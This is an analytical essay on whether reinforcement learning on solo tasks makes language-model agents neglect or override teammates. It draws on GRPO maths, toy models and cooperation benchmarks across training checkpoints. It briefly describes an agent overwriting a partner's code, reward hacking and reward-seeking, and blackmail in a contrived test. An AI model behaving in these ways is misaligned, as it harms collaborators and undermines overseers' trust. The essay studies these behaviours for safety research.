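# Does reinforcement learning on solo tasks teach language models to treat every task as theirs alone?

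## The question and the training it concerns

A language model is a computer program that generates text by predicting one piece at a time. An agent is a language model connected to tools that let it open files, run commands and send messages. Developers train many agents on mathematics and programming problems that one model solves alone, and companies then use those agents alongside other agents and people. How much this solo training affects the way agents behave when they work with others is an open question in AI safety.

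*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes two coding agents that worked on the same Python library, Outlines. Each worked in a private copy of the code, called a branch, and the version-control program git merged the two branches at the end. Agent A added a registry of filters, including a function named `register_filter`. Agent B rewrote a class in the same file to build a different feature. A told B which lines its registry occupied. B told A about the rewrite and wrote that the merge should combine both sets of changes cleanly. Git found no conflicts, but B's rewrite had replaced the region that held A's functions, and the merged program stopped with an error because `register_filter` no longer existed.

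B finished its own part at the cost of A's, but its messages read as if it expected A's code to survive, so they don't support calling it a bad colleague. One suspicion is that training pushes agents toward this behavior. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is training in which an automatic check, such as a known answer or a set of software tests, scores a model's attempts. In most RLVR, the model acts alone. The hypothesis is that after enough of this training, a model comes to treat any task as its own to complete, at the expense of teammates or a shared goal. *Compositional RL* (2026) reports a case in which training on individual reward raised a model's own score on a knowledge test by 6.2 points but lowered its group's score by 3.6. A lower group score alone is not evidence that the model was unwilling to cooperate.

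### How a language model becomes an agent

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026) reports that Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was pretrained on 15 trillion tokens. Pretraining exposes a model to plenty of writing about both teamwork and rivalry, but doesn't give it a particular job to do.

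Developers next use supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate example answers or whole records of an agent using tools. Many then add learning from human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which one they will choose, and the first model learns to produce answers that the second rates highly. The examples in both stages usually involve one user and one assistant.

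In RLVR, a program replaces the example and the rater. The model tries a problem, the program checks the result, and training makes the choices behind successful attempts more likely. Developers favour RLVR for mathematics and code because results there are easy to check and hard to dispute. They also mix and repeat these stages and run several kinds of reinforcement learning side by side, which makes it harder to attribute a change in the model to any one of them. Preference learning is often reinforcement learning too, so evidence that "reinforcement learning" changed a model may not involve solo problems. The cleanest comparison is between two checkpoints (saved copies of one model at different stages of its training), one from just before RLVR and one from just after.

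### One solo episode, turn by turn

A solo episode is one training attempt in which a model acts alone and no teammate is affected by the score. In *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe the full training setup for a coding agent, including the wording of the prompt. They trained Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, on 3,472 tasks from real software projects.

The episode opens with a system prompt that begins "You are an autonomous software engineer working in a sandboxed development environment". A second message contains a bug report. The agent has five tools, for viewing a file, editing it, running shell commands, running the project's tests and submitting. It makes one tool call per turn, reads the result, and has at most 50 turns.

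In one example, the bug concerned numerical precision in a scientific library. The agent found the relevant tolerance in the test file at turn 3, changed one line at turn 7, ran the matching test at turn 8 and submitted at turn 11. Submission ended the episode and triggered more tests, which the agent could not see. They all passed, so the score was 1. If any had failed, it would have been 0. In another episode, a typo in an error message reduced the score for an otherwise correct fix to 0.

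*SWE-World* (2026) states the same rule formally. A task consists of a repository *R*, a starting version *b*, a problem description *d* and a set of tests *U*. The agent produces a patch *P*, which is a set of changes to the code. The reward *r* equals 1 if and only if every required test in *U* passes after *P* is applied. This is an outcome reward, which scores the final result and not the steps that led to it. Li and colleagues have the agent attempt each task eight times, and the standard version of the method reinforces an attempt when its reward is above the average of the eight.

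Unlike most people at work, the agent has no teammates, and none of its five tools sends a message. No one else needs its 50 turns, so it makes no difference to anyone else whether it uses all of them or stops at 11. Nobody inherits the code afterwards. *LEGO-RL* (2026), a training system for coding agents, runs every trial in a fresh, isolated sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. The isolation helps keep scores reliable by preventing other processes from disturbing the files, but it also means that no one gains or loses by what the agent does.

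Solo training does take account of other people's work in one way. The hidden tests cover the software's existing behaviour as well as the reported bug, so an agent that breaks somebody's earlier work can lose the point. Li and colleagues describe a sweeping rewrite of an interface that passed the test aimed at the bug but broke an older one and scored 0. Agent B's rewrite in Outlines was similar, but no test in B's copy could have caught the damage, because A's functions had never been in that copy. Solo training can penalise an agent for damaging a colleague's finished, tested work, but not for damaging work the colleague is doing at the same time.

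### Self-centred task framing

Self-centred task framing is a language model's hypothesised habit of treating a task as its own to complete and be judged on, and others as tools, obstacles or background.

*Working alone* is doing everything oneself, as when a student on a group project writes the whole report overnight. *Withholding* is failing to give help that would take no effort, as when a passenger hears that the train has changed platform and doesn't tell the stranger waiting at the old one. *Overriding* is disrupting others' work or going against their wishes, as when someone takes a flatmate's washing out of the machine mid-cycle to start their own.

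The term describes behaviour, such as whether an agent delegates, passes on a useful fact or deletes a colleague's file. An observer can count these actions without assuming that the model has a self, feels that anything belongs to it or cares about its score.

Each sign can have an innocent explanation. A small job may go fastest with one person, and keeping out of a colleague's files may be tact. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes swarms of agents that built a computer game in a shared code repository. Agents running on two older Claude models edited the same files and failed to merge most of their changes. Agents running on two newer models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, merged far more, largely because each agent kept to its own files. That counts as working alone, but it also fixed a real problem. Agents running on Sonnet 5, a still newer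 model, shared files and merged their changes, so separation was not the only fix.

The most important distinction is between two failures that can look identical from the outside. In a cooperation failure, a model is able to help but doesn't, while in a competence failure, it tries to work together but lacks the skill.

### Rival explanations

The most obvious alternative to the hypothesis is that models lack the skill to work with a partner. Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed team runs by hand and attributed 42% of the failures to an agent carrying on as though its partner's work did not exist, even though the partner had clearly announced it. They call this a failure to model the partner's work. A reader who favours the hypothesis could call it treating the partner as background, and the record of the run would not show which description is right. Solo training might even cause this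 lack of skill, because a model that never meets a partner gets no practice with one, but that is a weaker claim than the hypothesis. The two explanations can be told apart when helping is easy, because a willing but unskilled agent should still pass on a fact when doing so takes one message.

A model may also treat its prompt as a game to be won. Experiments on cooperation often specify players, rounds and points, which makes their prompts resemble textbook exercises where the clever answer is the selfish one. The same model might behave quite differently if the prompt described an office. This explanation overlaps with the first suspicion, since long practice on scored problems could teach a model to try to maximise a score wherever it can. Testing it requires varying the wording of the prompt as well as comparing checkpoints.

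Models may also carry over habits from SFT or preference training. An assistant that has learned to answer one user fully, in one go, may do the same among colleagues. Khatua and colleagues make a similar conjecture, that models learn to be cautious and to resist claims they cannot verify. This is sensible when a user may be trying to mislead them, but they also cannot verify what a teammate on another branch tells them. The conjecture is plausible, but they ran no training experiment to test it.

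The last possible explanation is the software and instructions around the agent. In the Outlines case, neither agent could open the other's branch. The prompt gave each agent one feature and told it to prevent merge conflicts, and git reported none. Wording alone seems to explain little. Khatua and colleagues revised their prompt repeatedly for marginal gains, and Anthropic tried three ways of organising its game-building swarms with little difference in the results. Neither finding rules out the rest of the set-up as a cause, and isolation on separate branches looks like a serious handicap for humans as well as agents.

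| Explanation | Before and after RLVR | When help is easy and free | What should change the behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-centred framing from solo RLVR | The signs grow | The agent often withholds it | Training with partners and a shared score |
| Lack of coordination skill | Failures persist or shrink as ability grows | The agent gives it | Practice, or a simpler way to coordinate |
| Prompt read as a game | The signs follow the wording at either stage | The agent withholds it if the prompt suggests a contest | A prompt without rivals or points |
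| Habits from SFT or preference training | The signs are there before RLVR | Either, depending on the habit | Different examples or ratings |
| Surrounding software and instructions | The same checkpoint varies between set-ups | The agent gives it where the set-up makes the need visible | Shared files, better tools, clearer duties |

The rows can all be partly true at once. For instance, training with partners would give an agent both practice and a different reward, so any improvement that followed would fit the first two rows equally well.

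### Why the question matters now

Agents now routinely work in groups. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes the largest example so far, a group that resolved a famous mathematical question about the equations of fluid motion. The group had around 10,000 agents running at once, and agents sent 2.7 million messages during the work. Solo training therefore does not rule out teamwork on that scale.

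Commercial tools have gone the same way. In February 2026, Anthropic added agent teams to Claude Code, its programming tool, so that a lead agent can delegate to teammates working in parallel (Osmani, 2026, *Claude Code Swarms*). The teammates share a task list, according to Anthropic's documentation. Kimi's *Agent Swarm* puts up to 300 subagents under one main agent. Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* describes how Claude agents inside the company share the daily maintenance of a codebase while people set the goals and review the output.

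Many of these teams have a leader or give each agent its own task, which may hide the problem. Anthropic observes that agents work well together when they can treat one another as tools, sending a clear request and getting back a result, but have trouble when the others are long-lived peers with their own goals.

*Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (Epoch AI, August 2025) predicted that hard-coded team set-ups would fade as models were trained to coordinate. Its example was Claude Research, for which Anthropic's engineers had written a prompt specifying the subagents' roles and how many to create. Epoch AI compared such instructions to telling a model to think step by step, which better training had made unnecessary. It wrote that it would not be surprised if, within "the next year or two", leading laboratories announced models explicitly trained to coordinate.

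The first large instance came in under six months, when the Kimi Team used reinforcement learning to train an orchestrator, an agent that divides up a task and creates subagents. The team kept the subagents frozen, so they learned nothing from the joint result. To guard against what it calls serial collapse, in which the orchestrator settles into doing everything itself, the team added a temporary reward for creating subagents. This tendency to work alone need not come from earlier solo training, since an orchestrator that is still bad at delegating may score better without help.

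Training the whole team together took longer to arrive. In November 2026, Zarov, Course and colleagues published *Avalon-M1*, in which they trained up to nine agents together on one collective reward and noted how little work of this kind existed. They are at General Reasoning, which is not one of the leading laboratories Epoch AI had in mind. OpenAI described its mathematical swarm without saying whether the model had ever trained with partners. DeepLearning.AI's newsletter *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Family, New Ways to Train Robots, Models Invoking Models* reports that GPT-5.6 has a mode for directing subagents and that OpenAI revealed little about how it built the model. So Epoch AI was right that such training would come, and about when, but how widely the biggest developers use it is not public. The agents in *Avalon-M1* offered one another more help as training went on, which one would expect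 if the reward shapes the habit, but also if the agents were getting better at working together.

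## What a solo reward selects for and what it leaves undecided

RLVR makes some of a model's behaviours more frequent and others less so, and the update rule determines which. One widely used rule is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced with its DeepSeekMath model. Li and colleagues trained their coding agent on the same principle.

### How one update works

The model attempts the same problem *G* times and a program scores each attempt. For pass-or-fail scores, *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives the rule as

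*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − *m*) / *d*

where *r*ᵢ is 1 if attempt *i* passes and 0 if it fails, and *m* and *d* are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. *A*ᵢ is the attempt's advantage. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative one less likely, in proportion to its size.

Suppose five of eight attempts pass. The mean is 5/8, or 0.625, and the standard deviation is √(0.625 × 0.375), or about 0.484. Each pass then gets an advantage of (1 − 0.625)/0.484, about +0.77, and each failure gets (0 − 0.625)/0.484, about −1.29, so the eight advantages sum to zero. If only one attempt passes, it gets +2.65. If all eight pass, or all fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that dividing by the standard deviation produces larger advantages for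 problems that the model nearly always or almost never solves.

In GRPO, an attempt gets a higher advantage when the others in its group do badly. But the attempts never interact, so none can help or obstruct another, and this comparison can't teach a model how to beat rivals.

An outcome reward gives every step in an attempt the same advantage. Suppose an agent reads the project's history to see who last edited a file, then fixes the bug and passes. Training reinforces the reading as much as the fix. If reading the history makes no difference to passing, it will appear at the same rate in failed attempts, and the credit and blame will roughly cancel over thousands of problems. Training therefore favors behavior that tends to go with passing, whether or not it caused the pass.

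### When consulting others pays

A toy model with two options and invented success rates illustrates what this means for teamwork. An agent either consults others before acting, with probability *p*, or acts straight away. In a solo episode there is nobody to consult, so the nearest equivalent is something like stopping to ask a question that no one will answer. Let *C* be the success rate when the agent consults and *N* the rate when it doesn't. Its average score is *pC* + (1 − *p*)*N*.

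Training adjusts the log-odds of consulting, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). The gradient, which is the rate at which the average score rises as the log-odds rise, is

*p*(1 − *p*)(*C* − *N*)

GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which rescales this quantity without changing its sign. If the agent initially consults 20% of the time, *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.16.

| Case | Success if consulting | Success if not | Gradient |
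|---|---|---|---|
| Solo episode, consulting is free | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Solo episode, consulting uses up limited steps | 50% | 60% | −0.016 |
| Team episode | 70% | 25% | +0.072 |

In the first case, the agent has no incentive to change and goes on consulting 20% of the time. In the second, it has a fixed number of turns, like the 50 that Li and colleagues allowed, so asking questions that go unanswered leaves it fewer turns for running tests. In the team episode, asking might reveal that a colleague is about to rewrite the same class. Solo training therefore reduces consultation only where consulting lowers the agent's reward, and otherwise leaves the inherited habit unchanged.

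The erosion also slows as the habit becomes rare. At a learning rate of 1, the second case takes about 70 updates to bring consultation from 20% to 10%, and about 950 more to bring it to 1%. Recovery is slow for the same reason. At 1%, a team episode pushes the agent toward consulting only a sixteenth as strongly as it did at 20%. Only 8% of groups of eight attempts would include any consultation, compared with 83% at the start, and GRPO can't reinforce consultation in a group where it never occurs. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues more generally that exploration determines which behaviours and motivations the reward is applied to.

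*Alignment by Socialization* (2026) instead models copies of an agent as a population that grows or shrinks with the rewards it receives. The key quantity is how often human users reward the agent for working on the task in a given situation. That frequency is below 1 because users sometimes prefer the agent to stop and ask. A test suite that checks only the finished code sets it to 1 in every situation, so an agent that must choose between asking and working gains nothing by asking. This is the same as the second case, except that asking here forfeits the entire reward.

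All this assumes that the same *p* applies to solo and team episodes. If it does, then with these numbers consultation would increase once team episodes made up more than about 18% of training. But a model that can tell whether it has teammates may learn a separate habit for each setting, in which case learning to consult much less in solo episodes need not harm its teamwork.

### Habits that the reward ignores

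The gradient in the two-option model equals the covariance between consulting and passing, that is, how far the two go together. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derived a general version of this result and found that it was the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. For any trait that an observer can score from the model's output,

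change in the average trait = Cov(*ω*, *s*)

where *s* is the amount of the trait in an output and *ω* is the output's probability after the update divided by its probability before. A trait can spread because it accompanies success, even though the reward never refers to it.

Their main experiment is closely related to the question of consultation. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small model, on arithmetic questions with four possible answers. Each prompt included somebody's suggested answer, which was right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time depending on the run, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. After 100 updates, models trained on suggestions that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong suggestion in a separate test. Models from the 10% and 25% runs hardly responded to suggestions, and neither did models trained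 without any.

So a reward that made no reference to other people taught a model to defer to them when deferring increased the reward. Copying an answer is very different from cooperating, and in this case it made the model worse. The runs without suggestions are the closest match to solo training, but they can't show whether an established habit of following suggestions would survive it, because the model rarely followed suggestions to begin with.

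A second experiment by Soubki and colleagues gives better evidence on survival. They tracked 15 internal features of a larger model while it learned school mathematics. Features initially associated with correct answers generally became more active, while those associated with wrong answers generally became less active. Five features unrelated to correctness stayed near their starting levels overall, although some moved temporarily. But the run lasted only 20 updates and included a small penalty for departing from the original model. *Part I* (2025) describes such a penalty as part of standard GRPO. The penalty discourages changes that bring no reward, so it protects inherited habits to some extent. Developers can leave it out, as Soubki and colleagues did in the arithmetic runs.

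Habits may also change when no pressure acts on them. Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, proved that RLVR permits unlimited drift in the language of a model's written reasoning, whereas SFT does not. The drift appeared when models trained on reasoning tasks that were new to them. If a model's language can grow stranger while its answers stay correct, a habit of considering colleagues could presumably decay in the same way.

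Random rewards can change a model too. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) rewarded answers to mathematics problems by coin toss. The accuracy of one checkpoint of the open model OLMo-2 rose from 13.5% to 80% in its best run, though the average gain across the 16 runs was 4.5 points. An earlier checkpoint barely improved when given the same answers and rewards, so the result depended heavily on what the model could already do.

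Neither finding shows that solo training pushes models in a consistent direction. If a habit only drifts, it should move toward more consultation about as often as toward less, unless the model already leans one way. For the hypothesis of self-centred framing to hold, solo training would have to push different models in the same direction.

### Three goals with the same score

The behaviour of the agent that fixed the tolerance in the scientific library fits at least three goals: "I finish my task", "the task gets finished" and "the grader passes it". In a solo episode, only the agent can finish the task, and if the tests are sound, the grader passes it exactly when the work is done. All three goals lead to the same one-line change and the same score of 1, so another thousand episodes of the same kind would not distinguish between them.

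Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, write *R*ᵢ for the payoff that agent *i* gets from its own tasks and *W* for the sum of all the agents' payoffs. With ten agents, an action can raise *R*ᵢ while lowering *W*, but when there is only one agent, *W* equals *R*₁. A solo episode therefore gives the same reward to an agent that maximizes its own payoff as to one that maximizes the group's.

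| Situation with a teammate | "I finish my task" | "The task gets finished" | "The grader passes it" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The teammate already has a working fix | Write another one | Use the teammate's | Use whichever fix will earn credit |
| The teammate needs a fact that the agent has | No reason to send it, or to refuse | Send it | Send it if the score is for the joint result |
| The agent's change would break the teammate's unfinished work | Go ahead | Find a change that keeps both | Go ahead unless the tests cover the teammate's part |

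The rows correspond to working alone, withholding and overriding. An agent with the first goal is indifferent to its teammate rather than hostile. In the withholding row, even a mild habit of answering questions would make it send the fact.

In solo training, the grader can also differ from the other two if faulty tests let a wrong program pass. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, separates reward hacking from reward-seeking, which means actively reasoning about what will score well and acting on it. A reward-seeking model may decline to cheat because it expects the grader to detect it. It then behaves as the designers wanted, but without the motive they wanted. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that the assumptions behind reward-seeking also make a family of related motives plausible.

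### "What should I do?" and "What should we do?"

Wanting the team to succeed does not settle how an agent should reason about its part. The economist Michael Bacharach addressed this in his work on team reasoning, including a 1999 paper on cooperation. In the game Hi-Lo, a standard example, two players each choose High or Low without talking. If both choose High, each gets 10; if both choose Low, each gets 1; if they differ, neither gets anything.

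High is obviously right, but asking "what should I do?" does not quite lead to that answer. High is my better choice only if I think the chance that you will choose it is more than 1 in 11, and you have to make the same judgement about me. Kindness doesn't help, because we already want the same outcomes. If we each ask "what should we do?", the answer is that both of us should choose High, and each of us then does our part. Robert Sugden, another economist, developed a version of this reasoning in 2014 that emphasises mutual benefit. In his version, people join in a practice that benefits each of them when they have reason to expect the others to do the same.

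Helping a teammate at no loss to oneself is an easier problem than Hi-Lo. In the setting that Yadav and colleagues describe, an agent can send a teammate information without changing its own payoff. If it cares only about that payoff and asks "what should I do?", it has no reason to prefer either option. If it asks "what should we do?", it should send the information, because doing so raises the total payoff. They also instruct every agent to maximise the total, and argue that either following this instruction or reasoning as a team should be enough to make agents help.

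Two agents editing one file are closer to Hi-Lo. Both may want both features to work, yet each can make a sensible choice given its guess about the other, and the merge can still break. That would be a coordination failure between agents with a good goal. Solo training gives no practice in asking "What should we do?", because with only one agent the answer is the same as for "What should I do?", but it doesn't penalise asking it either.

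### What more varied training would favour

Developers train agents on thousands of different problems, and this variety may affect which habits prevail. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, studies why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures on a trait. The team checked the framework on several training pipelines and models.

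An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, suggests that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. It compares reasoning about reward with habits that work in only one environment. The outcome depends on how much better the model scores with one approach than with the other, how fast it improves at each, and how far practice in one environment carries over to the rest. Reasoning about reward improves with practice in every environment, so with enough environments it can become dominant even if it was rare at first. *Physics of RL* warns against taking its details too seriously, and notes that much of the argument would also apply to other patterns of thought that raise reward in many environments.

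Training on varied solo tasks could reinforce a self-centred goal, "I finish my task", but it could equally reinforce "the task gets finished", since both work in every solo environment. They lead to the same actions, so neither scores higher, and there is no obvious reason for one to improve faster or carry over further. More variety should therefore strengthen a general drive to complete tasks without settling whether the model itself must complete them, because none of these environments includes a second agent.

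Varied training could well favour "the grader passes it" over the other two, because it applies wherever there is a grader and scores higher when the tests are faulty. That still wouldn't make the model self-centred. A model trained to pass the grader should help its teammates if it is told the score is for the joint result, and stop helping if it is told the score is individual. Changing only the description of the scoring would therefore distinguish it from a self-centred model.

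If the reward is neutral between two goals, one goal's head start may matter more than anything in the training itself. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* examines how a model's properties before reinforcement learning affect the outcome, including through what it calls rich-get-richer dynamics. *Physics of RL* includes one such mechanism, in which the model improves fastest at the approach it uses most.

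This complicates the first case in the two-option model. An agent that consults 20% of the time gets four times as much practice at working without consulting as it does at consulting. Both approaches may start at 50% success, but after a while going straight ahead might succeed 60% of the time and consulting 55%. The gradient then falls from zero to −0.008. Training can therefore discourage consultation because it was less common, even if it was equally successful at first. The same process would favour consultation if the agent began by consulting most of the time.

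### The case against the hypothesis

The theoretical case for self-centred framing is weaker than it first looks. Pretraining text is full of people working together. They review one another's code, answer strangers' questions and leave notes for whoever maintains the program next. Later training rewards helpfulness to a user. A model entering RLVR therefore already has some disposition to cooperate, and a solo reward puts no pressure on the parts of that disposition that don't lower the score in a solo episode. Most acts of cooperation never come up in these episodes. For example, an agent working alone can't be penalised for telling a teammate about a changed function, because it has no teammate.

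Some solo rewards may favour considerate work. Hidden tests can penalise damage to existing code, so an agent that looks into why earlier programmers wrote a function as they did may pass more often. Training would then reinforce its attention to other people's code along with its fixes. This can happen without anyone intending it, just as Soubki and colleagues did not intend their model to follow bad advice.

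Habits from earlier training stages can also be hard to remove. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied unwanted traits in a version of Google's Gemini that had gone through SFT but no reinforcement learning. Filtering out examples that displayed a trait often failed to remove it. For two traits, confusion about the date and blackmail in a contrived test, the main cause was the model that had written the training examples. With some small sets of prompts, having a different model write the answers eliminated the trait, while deleting the prompts did not. These results suggest that SFT can strongly shape a model's behavior, though they don't show that its effects survive a long run of RLVR. They also support a rival explanation of bad teamwork, because a model could learn bad teamwork from its SFT examples as easily as good teamwork.

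The worry that RLVR makes models attend to the grader is better supported, but even it does not hold everywhere. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) could not reproduce an earlier finding of that kind in the open model Olmo 3.

This argument's most serious weakness is its assumption that cooperation uses no resources during solo training. Real training runs limit turns and length, and explaining a plan, asking for confirmation and waiting for a reply all use some of that allowance. The pressure against these habits may be small in any one episode, but it can add up over the many episodes of a large run. How the model behaves when someone can answer then depends largely on whether it has learned "don't ask when nobody can answer" or simply "don't ask", and a solo score cannot distinguish the two.

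If RLVR discourages cooperation because cooperating takes time, it should reduce lengthy cooperation, such as discussing a plan before starting, more than it reduces passing on a fact in a single message. Comparing checkpoints could test this. If one-message help fell just as sharply, the time spent consulting would not explain the drop, and it would be considerably more plausible that the model had learned to treat every task as its own.

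## Cooperation measured before and after each stage of training

The most direct way to test the hypothesis is to put successive checkpoints of one model in the same situations. Comparisons of finished commercial models, such as *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), can find differences between companies but can't trace them to a stage of training. In *COOPSHIFT*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) compared 21 checkpoints from seven families of open models. The models are small, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). From each family they took the base model (which has only been through pretraining), the model after SFT, and a later model they call aligned.

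Four families of aligned models used direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts a model using pairs of better and worse answers. Two used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which scores answers with a model of human preferences. Only DeepSeekMath used reinforcement learning on maths problems, so the average difference between SFT and aligned models is mostly evidence about preference training.

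Liu and colleagues had each checkpoint play against copies of itself in seven social dilemmas, with 84 payoff settings in total. They ran each setting five times for 200 rounds. In the prompt, they gave a 99% chance of another round, asked the model to aim for long-run points, and showed it either the last two rounds or the last forty. The model wrote a rationale before each choice. It also made one-off decisions, with no past rounds and no mention of future ones.

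### A public goods game in numbers

In one setting of the public goods game, three players start each round with one point. Each can keep it or put it into a pool. The game multiplies the pool by 1.8 and divides it equally, so each point contributed gives every player 0.6 points, including those who kept theirs.

| Own choice | Neither other player contributes | One does | Both do |
|---|---|---|---|
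| Contribute | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Keep | 1.0 | 1.6 | 2.2 |

A player gets 0.4 points more by keeping the point than by contributing it, whatever the others do. But each player gets 1.8 points if all three contribute and only 1.0 if nobody does.

When the game is repeated, even a player who cares only about its own score should contribute if the other two will contribute until somebody keeps a point and then never again. Keeping a point gains 0.4 once but loses 0.8 in every later round. With a 99% chance of each further round, a player can expect 99 more, so the expected loss is about 79 points. If the others never contribute, contributing loses 0.4 a round. A low contribution rate can therefore come from selfishness, a reasonable belief that the others won't contribute, or a group's failure to recover after a bad start.

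### The memory curse

*The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper with the same first author, tested seven finished models in four games of up to 500 rounds and varied how many past rounds the prompt showed. In 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation fell as the visible history grew. For example, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92.1% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma when it could see two past rounds, and 20.6% when it could see eighty.

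*The Memory Curse* proposes that models cooperate less when they see a long history because one player's defection provokes retaliation, and both stay visible for many rounds. The researchers tested this by replacing the history with invented records of cooperation, keeping the prompt the same length, and much of the lost cooperation returned. They also trained Mistral-7B to imitate examples of reasoning about long-run consequences in the public goods game. With eighty rounds visible, its cooperation rose by 14.7 to 79.3 percentage points across the four games, although the examples came from only one of them. This suggests that the model lacked skill more than willingness to cooperate. But 98% of the examples ended in a decision to cooperate, so the model may have partly learned to choose cooperation regardless of the reasoning.

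In CoopShift, most of this weakness was already present after SFT. Across the six games with two options per player, showing models forty past rounds instead of two lowered cooperation by 1.2 points in base models, 8.1 after SFT and 10.9 in aligned models. SFT models therefore already had 6.9 points of the 9.8-point gap between base and aligned models. The further 2.8 points could easily be chance, given how much the model families differ.

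The longer history lowered cooperation in every family's SFT model, but not always by more than in the base model. In InternLM2, cooperation fell by 7.6 points in the base model, 2.3 in the SFT model and 2.8 in the aligned model. In OLMo-3, the drop was largest after SFT, at 13.5 points, and DPO reduced it to 8.9.

When copies of a model play each other, changing the checkpoint also changes its partners, and so the history it sees. Liu and colleagues therefore gave SFT and aligned models the same saved records from public goods games and compared their next choices with the records shown and hidden. When another round was likely, seeing the records lowered contributions by 16.3 points in SFT models and 22.0 in aligned ones. When the prompt described the round as the last, the drop was larger in SFT models, at 15.7 points compared with 12.0 in aligned ones. The records clearly affect both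 kinds of model, but this test doesn't establish that the later training makes models more sensitive to them.

In another test with scripted histories, models at all three stages contributed 73.7% of the time on average when told that the round was the last, and 73.2% when told that another was likely. A player that maximised its own points would contribute nothing in a last round, so a consistent calculation of self-interest doesn't explain the lower cooperation in the long games.

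### Cooperation levels by game

The table gives average cooperation rates, in percent, with forty past rounds visible. It covers the five games in which all players have the same two options.

| Game | The cooperative choice | Base | SFT | Aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | Contribute to the pool | 58.2 | 37.7 | 37.0 |
| Common resource | Take less from a shared stock | 64.9 | 30.6 | 23.5 |
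| Donation | Pay a cost to benefit both other players | 53.8 | 13.9 | 9.7 |
| Volunteer's dilemma | Pay for a benefit that everyone gets if anyone volunteers | 75.6 | 46.9 | 39.7 |
| Assurance | Join a project that fails if too few take part | 86.8 | 76.4 | 78.0 |

The largest drop again comes at SFT. The trust game, in which one player decides whether to invest and two others decide whether to return money, has the same pattern. The traveler's dilemma is the exception. Two players each name a sum, and the one who names less receives a bonus at the other's expense, so high claims count as cooperative. On a scale from 0 to 100, average claims rose from 39.5 in base models to 67.1 after SFT, then fell to 61.6 in aligned models.

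Cooperation fell least in Assurance, the only one of the five games in which joining is the best choice for a player who expects the others to join. SFT and aligned models also responded more to the payoffs than base models did. In the public goods game, halving the return on a contributed point from 0.8 to 0.4 lowered the fitted contribution rate by 2.9 percentage points in base models, 9.8 after SFT and 10.5 in aligned models. Some of the apparent loss of cooperation may therefore be greater sensitivity to the payoffs.

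The base models are also a poor baseline because three of them, from SmolLM2, DeepSeekMath and Tülu 3, contributed at least 98% of the time at every payoff setting in the public goods game. These three families account for nearly all of the average fall in contributions after SFT. Contributions were higher after SFT than before in InternLM2, Nemotron-Cascade and Zephyr, and fell by less than three percentage points in OLMo-3, from about 10%.

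A model that makes the same choice almost every time may prefer one answer label. *The Memory Curse* used the label A0 for contributing in the public goods game and A3 for the highest claim in the traveler's dilemma. If CoopShift kept that order, a base model that habitually picks A0 would look cooperative in the first game and uncooperative in the second. SmolLM2's base model fits this pattern, since it contributed 99.9% of the time and made claims averaging 4 out of 100. Its high contribution rate is therefore weak evidence that pretraining made it cooperative and that SFT then removed that cooperation.

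The comparison between SFT and aligned models is safer, since both have learned to follow instructions, but which of them cooperates more can still depend on whether the test is a single decision or repeated play. In one-off public goods decisions, aligned models contributed 8.6 points more than SFT models. In repeated play with forty rounds visible, they contributed 0.8 points less. In the volunteer's dilemma, aligned models went from 2.7 points above SFT models in one-off decisions to 7.3 points below them in repeated play, and the difference moved in the same direction in all seven model families.

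### DeepSeekMath: a large fall after maths training

Of the model families, DeepSeekMath has the aligned stage closest to solo RLVR. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) reports reinforcement learning on about 144,000 school and competition maths questions, with 64 attempts at each. A reward model trained on whether answers were correct scored the attempts. This isn't quite RLVR, because no program checked each answer directly, but it was solo training on problems with known answers.

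The figures below are percentages from CoopShift, with forty past rounds visible, averaged over payoff settings.

| Game | Base | After SFT | After maths RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 98.8 | 35.7 | 3.8 |
| Common resource | 90.7 | 59.0 | 22.2 |
| Donation | 96.0 | 9.3 | 3.7 |
| Volunteer's dilemma | 96.9 | 41.0 | 14.3 |
| Assurance | 99.2 | 82.4 | 75.4 |
| Average | 96.3 | 45.5 | 23.8 |

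Maths training lowered cooperation in all five games, by 21.6 points on average. The other six model families changed by an average of −0.5 points between SFT and the aligned stage, and the largest fall among them was 6.6. A longer history also reduced cooperation more after maths training (9.7 points) than after SFT (5.6). The study's best evidence for the hypothesis is that the only aligned model trained by solo reinforcement learning on problems with known answers lost the most cooperation.

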